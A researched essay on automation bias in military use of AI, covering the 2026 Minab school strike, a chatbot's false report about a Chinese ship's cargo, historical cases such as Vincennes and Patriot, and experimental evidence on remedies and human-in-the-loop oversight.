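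The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 26 November. In October, officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). The government had not formally accepted responsibility either. Outsiders therefore know about the cause from satellite pictures and from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously.

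The pictures are the strongest evidence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard shared a compound in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Playground markings were visible from 2017, and the school had photographs of its pupils online.

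American target records still listed the site as military. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays this finding from the Los Angeles Times, adds that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and that its replacement is years late.

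Staff reviewed the site several times without correcting the record. The value of repeated review depends on what the reviewers examine. If five people each examined fresh pictures and had an even chance of noticing the school, all five would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. If all five read the same old record, they would be no more likely to notice the school than a single reviewer.

Reporters have also described failures of procedure. According to Common Dreams, CNN's sources said that senior officers bypassed warnings that target intelligence was out of date for the sake of "expediency". Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had made a 90 per cent cut to the teams that help commanders check that targets are military. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that it is unclear whether it used an optional process for verifying the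 intelligence behind them.

The role of AI is much harder to establish. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from this average how long anyone spent on the school, because many people worked at once and planners had listed some targets long before. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises accounts from officials who said the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blamed the outdated record, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

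Other officials have said nearly the opposite. In March, some told the New York Times that the mistake was human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. According to Newser's summary of that report, the school was on a long-standing list of fixed sites, and AI tools do less of the work on such targets. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026).

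Reports also differ on whether a language model was involved. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven, and The Decoder relays earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot apparently had no decisive role in choosing the school.

These accounts conflict less if one separates what caused the error from why nobody caught it. The old record could have put the school on a target list without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used outdated maps and databases. AI may have mattered at Minab by letting the force attack so many places in one day that staff had less time to check each one. This is a plausible inference, but confirming it would require the Pentagon to show how much checking the site received and how much a slower campaign would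 have allowed.

Palantir later changed Maven so that it would review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Keating. The change doesn't prove that the earlier version caused the strike, since a company may improve a product after an accident it wasn't to blame for. The change also might not have saved the school, because a second review of the same database would have returned the same wrong information. To catch the mistake, the new version would have needed access to the analyst's 2019 note or to other sources, such as public maps.

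Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. Lewis warned that AI can make these errors happen faster if it copies the way people already work. At Minab, even an operator who was very sceptical of AI might have approved the strike, because the false assumption was in a record that people had made.

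### The Chinese ship

At Minab, a correct note never reached the people who needed it. In another incident that spring, American forces nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a false intelligence report spread quickly across the military. According to the report, the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

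According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse a ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. Two of CNN's four anonymous sources said armed personnel were planning to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air.

Officials then determined that the chatbot had been wrong and called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The public accounts do not explain why they looked again. Armed forces would learn most from knowing the reason, because a planned check would be much more reassuring than a lucky question from a colleague. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and Central Command did not immediately comment.

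One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", though this is one person's opinion of how China would have responded. The boarding might have ended in an angry diplomatic protest, but a mistaken attack on the ship's crew could have been far more serious.

Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. It probably was if the analyst could have checked the manifest and did not. But Keating acknowledges that CNN did not report how the analyst used the chatbot. The analyst may have passed on the answer with a warning that someone else removed, or may have had no independent way to identify the parts.

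Jacquelyn Schneider, who studied the ground controllers and is a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain how uncertain their sources were. Schneider thinks AI makes this mistake easier to make, because it leaves an officer more confident in an assessment and less able to see where the data came from. A reader higher in the chain of command may not know that a chatbot was involved.

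Different parts of the American government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, according to officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's account of CNN's report. This may have added to the risk, because an officer who receives an assessment from another command would have no easy way to know what checks its author had to make.

### Bias, data, procedure and pace

The same outcome can have very different causes, and the evidence for each cause varies in quality.

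| Case | Operator's judgement | Data or software | Official procedure | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread or rejected correct data: established | Data correct, but the display was hard to read | People made the identification; effect uncertain | Minutes, during a battle |
| Patriot, 2003 | Crews accepted wrong identifications: established | System misidentified aircraft: established | Automatic default and repetitive drills: documented | Very little time to decide |
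| Lavender, from 2023 | Unclear, because orders may have limited checking | About 10% of names wrong: reported | Brief checks allowed: reported, but the military disputes it | About 20 seconds per target: reported |
| Minab, 2026 | Unknown | Outdated record: widely reported | Warnings bypassed and checking teams cut: reported | Over 1,000 targets in a day; effect on this strike inferred |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Analyst used a false answer: reported | Chatbot misidentified the cargo: reported | Differing standards: reported, with no proven link | Forces mobilised quickly; effect uncertain |

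Operators clearly accepted a machine's mistake in the Patriot shootdowns, and an analyst probably did in the ship case. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake, disregarding correct data from their system. At Minab, the strongest evidence points to faulty data and procedure. Someone who read only the headlines might count the recent incidents as examples of people trusting AI too much. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) has such a headline, but its summary also lists outdated intelligence and cuts to civilian-harm staff.

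These causes also reinforce one another. A faster pace gives people less time to find bad data, and a procedure that rewards output gives them less reason to look for it. An inquiry that examined only whether the last operator was biased would miss most of these causes and how they interact.

### Why incidents do not give a rate

These cases do not show that people in armed forces usually rely on AI too much. To estimate how often people accept an AI system's mistakes, a researcher would need to know how many mistakes they had the chance to correct and how many of those they accepted. Public incidents include only a few of the accepted mistakes.

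Consider two invented forces that have had the same number of scandals:

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that staff saw | 200 | 20 |
| Mistakes that staff corrected | 190 | 10 |
| Mistakes that staff accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Accepted mistakes that became public | 2 | 2 |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 5% | 50% |

A newspaper reader would see two incidents in each force. Staff in Force B are ten times as likely to accept a wrong output, but Force A's software is wrong more often, so both forces let through the same number of mistakes.

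Corrections are especially likely to go unreported, because an analyst who notices a false label and deletes it is just doing her job. The chatbot's error about the Chinese ship became public because it spread far before anyone found it and because sources then spoke to CNN. If a colleague had caught it within five minutes, the public would probably never have learned of it.

Many of the machine's mistakes that people accept also stay hidden. If a force never investigates a mistaken strike, it will record the strike as a success, and launchers that everyone overlooked go unrecorded. When someone ignores a correct warning, investigators may blame poor judgement without noticing that the person trusted the machine too little.

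Successes are just as hard to count, because armed forces rarely reveal when they used AI. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command said that Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets in strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, which tracks civilian harm in war, says this was the first time the US had disclosed using AI in individual strikes. Nobody outside the military knows how many earlier strikes used such tools.

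Collecting incidents in a database does not solve these problems, and may add new ones. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), states that Maven's recommendations contributed to the Minab strike, although officials have disagreed about this. An AI system wrote the entry's summary from a press article. A researcher who counted the entry would treat a disputed inference as a settled case of AI causing harm.

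The Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 2003 while some 60 Patriot units were deployed, which created millions of possible encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft. With so many encounters, even a very rare fault could lead to a shootdown. Two shootdowns is a very low rate, but it includes only the cases in which every safeguard failed at once. Measuring how readily crews trusted Patriot when it was wrong would require knowing how many false identifications they rejected.

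## What corrects misplaced trust

If the US Army had told its Patriot crews in 2003 to trust the system less, the crews might have spared two friendly aircraft, but they might also have let a real missile through. A good remedy helps people reject wrong outputs while still accepting right ones, but few remedies do this reliably. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. A remedy reportedly made people's reliance more appropriate in seven of them, made it less appropriate in five, and had no clear effect in six.

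### Explanations

An explanation can show users where the software went wrong, but only if they read it closely. Many instead treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If so, an explanation will help mainly when it makes checking much easier.

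In the first of five experiments, 340 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In the small and medium mazes, the highlighting did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong answer. In the largest mazes, which were slow to solve by eye, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were right more often. In later experiments, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a correct answer earned them more money.

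In twenty seconds, the air-defence analyst would struggle to check a sentence about how an aircraft turned. A display showing the aircraft's track beside the nearest scheduled flight would be much easier to check and would probably do more to stop her accepting a wrong label.

The maze explanations always exposed the mistake, which real explanations often fail to do. A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer without any error as obvious as a line through a wall. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. But a cited source helps only if it is correct, and at Minab a link to the target record would have led an officer to the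 same outdated entry.

### Showing how sure the system is

The analyst could use confidence figures to decide which labels to check first. Suppose the software gives 80 labels a confidence of 95 per cent and another 20 labels 60 per cent. If these figures are accurate, about four of the 80 labels and eight of the 20 will be wrong. If she checked only the 20, she would examine a fifth of the labels and could catch about two-thirds of the mistakes.

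The same habit can mislead her if the software is overconfident. If only 85 per cent of the 80 labels are actually right, 12 are wrong, and she will never look at those 12 of the 20 mistakes.

Underconfident AI does harm too. In two experiments reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people disregarded more good advice when the AI understated its confidence, so its help improved their accuracy less.

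An air force can compare the software's confidence figures with the results of its own tests. But if an enemy uses a decoy that was not in the tests, the software may mislabel it with 95 per cent confidence. Even accurate figures are of limited use to someone who cannot find a better answer, as Steyvers and colleagues found when they matched a chatbot's wording to its real confidence.

### Making people think first

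Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt quick judgements. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on people using AI advice. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. The table compares the forcing designs with ordinary designs that showed the advice and an explanation at once.

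| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. With them, people chose the right ingredient 19 percentage points more often when the AI's advice was wrong. But the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, and the figures imply that accuracy on those fell from about 72 per cent, when people saw the advice at once, to about 67 per cent.

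People found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An armed force that let its officers vote on an interface might therefore choose the one that left them most exposed to the AI's mistakes. The forcing designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to those who do not.

Corrections also take time. An analyst with twenty seconds cannot wait thirty for a label, but a staff planning a strike for the next day could easily write down its own estimate first, though that might make it too attached to the estimate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from only 27 people, in which a person's first answer differed from an AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they were least sure of their own, but only 35.9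 per cent when they were most sure. This is sensible if people are usually right when they feel sure, but an officer who is confident and wrong will probably reject the correction.

Forcing steps can even make automation bias worse, according to research cited in *Who Does What?* (2026). The paper also mentions the "alert fatigue" of physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Similarly, an officer who must tick a box marked "I have considered alternatives" 200 times a day may soon tick it without doing so.

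### Displays for people supervising several vehicles

US Army researchers have studied how much of a machine's reasoning to show someone who is busy with several tasks. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a simulated convoy of one crewed vehicle, one ground robot and one drone. A software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong. Different participants saw different amounts of its reasoning.

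In one experiment, participants had information about events on a convoy's current route but not on the route suggested by an agent called RoboLeader. Those who saw the agent's reasons for its suggestion were less complacent than those who did not. But when the researchers added detail that could be interpreted in several ways, complacency returned, performance fell and participants' trust matched the agent's quality less well.

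In the other experiment, participants had information about both routes. Seeing the agent's reasons had little effect on their complacency, perhaps because they could already compare the routes themselves. The ambiguous detail again seemed to make them more complacent, and they decided faster. Adding every available fact to a display could therefore undo the benefit of the useful ones.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), had a more favourable result. People directed several uncrewed vehicles with an agent that offered a main plan and a backup for each mission. The agent was wrong on three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. People performed better as the agent showed more of its reasoning, without taking longer or reporting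 a heavier workload.

People's trust in the agent also rose with transparency, although the agent was wrong just as often at every level. More trust in an agent that is no more accurate would normally be a bad sign, but people's decisions improved as well. They could probably see what the agent had considered and notice when it had left out the commander's wishes.

*Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a similar distinction from Hussein and colleagues' study of a simulated drone swarm. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on seeing how it worked led to more correct rejections. An analyst who trusts her software because it has always been right doesn't know when to expect errors, but if she knows that it ignores flight schedules, she can check them herself.

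### Training

Training can also teach people where a system fails. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which people searched for objects with a robot that worked less well around certain materials. Those who learned about this weakness in training tended to rely on the robot more appropriately. They also trusted it more and agreed with it more often where none of those materials were present.

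An air force can give such training only if it has tested the system in enough conditions to know where it fails. The lessons also go out of date when engineers update the software or the enemy changes tactics.

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as civilians. Military education could explain the difference, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they were better at the task to begin with. An academy could test the explanation by teaching half of a new class about automation bias in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and giving both halves the aircraft test between the two courses. If the half who had taken the course rejected more wrong advice and still accepted as much correct advice, the course would be the likely cause.

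Medical research gives some reason to expect modest results from teaching people about biases. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which making doctors follow certain steps at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than teaching them about biases beforehand. A doctor may remember the lesson without recognising that it applies to the case in front of her.

### A second reviewer

A second reviewer is most useful if she can catch mistakes that the first cannot. Suppose the software produces 100 wrong labels and each of two reviewers, working alone, would catch 60 of them. If the mistakes one reviewer misses are unrelated to those the other misses, the second will catch 60 per cent of the 40 that got past the first, leaving 16.

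Now suppose that both reviewers look at the same screen, and that 30 of the wrong labels look normal on it. Each reviewer catches 60 of the other 70. The first misses ten of those, and the second catches about nine of the ten. Neither can catch the 30 that look normal, so about 31 wrong labels will get through, nearly twice as many as before. Adding more reviewers at that screen could not reduce the total below 30.

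A force could make the second check more independent by giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as the raw radar data or a fresh satellite picture. It could also hide the software's label and the first reviewer's verdict until the second reviewer has given her own. Without such steps, the second reviewer may add little, like the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment. But an independent review takes about as long as doing the work again, so a force could probably do it only for its most serious decisions.

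### When people and AI do better together

These remedies would be unnecessary if people already combined their own judgement successfully with a machine's. To find out how often they do, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, such as chatbots, in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers.

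| Average difference, in standard deviations | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both reviews, people did better with AI than without it, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This gap remained with newer systems. The 2026 review included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so it probably provides little evidence about the strongest models now in use. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a measure of how well the AI did alone.

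In the 2024 review, combinations gained when people were better than the AI at the task, beating the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, they fell short of it by 0.54. One earlier set of experiments shows both patterns with AI systems that were equally accurate:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
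| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow software's advice. If that is right, better software will not by itself make a human reviewer more useful. An analyst who is right 90 per cent of the time can improve on software that is right 99 per cent of the time only if she overrules it very rarely and chooses those cases well.

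The kind of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions between fixed options, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. They gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images, though that gain could have been due to chance. Showing explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference. In the 2026 review, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but this is a correlation across very different experiments.

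Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person review all of it. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the 2024 review, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task, too few for a firm result. With more evidence by 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, though this too is only a correlation. At an air-defence post, for example, the software might search the sky for tracks while the analyst radioed aircraft and the commander decided how much risk justified firing.

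### Whether a human in the loop is a safeguard

Armed forces often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what a machine proposes. The two reviews show that requiring approval does not in itself make decisions more accurate, and can make them less accurate. But there are reasons to keep a person involved besides accuracy in experiments. Someone has to answer for a strike, and a person may notice that a situation is unlike anything the software was tested on.

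Whether she can do anything about it depends on her circumstances. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and her interventions have an effect. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, officers often could not have detected its errors in their brief checks.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently. It calls for explicit tests of reviewers' power instead of assurances that a human is in the loop. An exercise with planted wrong labels could be such a test if the force also recorded how many correct outputs the reviewers rejected and whether their objections arrived in time to stop the action.

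*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, goes further and calls human review incoherent for many uses of general-purpose AI. An officer who uses a narrow tool, such as face matching, can check whether its result fits the rest of the case. A chatbot that analyses the whole case does the officer's reasoning for her. To check it properly, she would have to redo the analysis, so the chatbot would save her no time.

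The argument is persuasive for a chatbot's summary of forty reports. It is weaker when an answer is easier to check than to produce, as with the highlighted routes in the largest mazes. If a detective asks a chatbot to find a statement that mentions a blue van, she can check the one it finds in a minute. But if the chatbot replies that no statement mentions one, she has to read them all to check.

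### What the rules require

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The text in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also calls for a responsible human chain of command. AGORA's summary, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), also lists rigorous testing and safeguards. The declaration has no legal force, and a state could satisfy the training clause without changing anyone's behaviour.

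American weapons policy is more binding on the country's own forces but does not cover all the relevant software. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and operator training, but it does not require a human in the loop for every attack. The directive concerns weapons, so it would not cover a chatbot that reads a ship's manifest. The strategy that Hegseth released in January 2026 aims to give many more people access to AI.

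The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced firm obligations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the November round ended with an agreement to keep talking. Opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the text, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The talks mainly concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so even a strong treaty might not change how an officer reviews a list of recommended targets.

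*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs and override them. The act applies to many police and border systems but exempts those used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Alertness may also not be enough, since one of the experiments described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* suggests that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour.

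### When caution goes too far

The same experiment tested three ways to stop people relying too much on language models. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but people generally followed less of the advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. A measure against automation bias that works this way will also produce algorithm aversion.

Suppose software labels 1,000 tracks and gets ten wrong. A crew catches five of the mistakes and wrongly rejects ten correct labels. After a course on the dangers of automation bias, the crew catches eight mistakes but rejects 60 correct labels. It now catches three more mistakes and rejects 50 more correct labels, so the course was worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label does more than about 17 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

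The course is worthwhile if the mistakes it helps the crew catch would have sent missiles at airliners, and rejecting a correct label only means calling an aircraft by radio. But it may get people killed if the correct labels the crew rejects are warnings of incoming missiles. A commander who counted only the caught mistakes would consider the course a success in both cases.

The effect of a warning about automation bias also depends on how much people already trust the machine. Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when a machine recommended them, so warning such officers could make them reject recommendations they should accept. Crews who approve nearly everything would benefit more from the same warning.

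As the software improves, extra caution also makes crews reject more correct labels for each additional mistake they catch. If a new version got only one label in 1,000 wrong, then in about every 3,300 tracks the crew's extra caution would catch one more mistake and reject about 167 more correct labels. Crews who kept their habits from the old version would reject correct warnings to guard against mistakes the software now rarely made.
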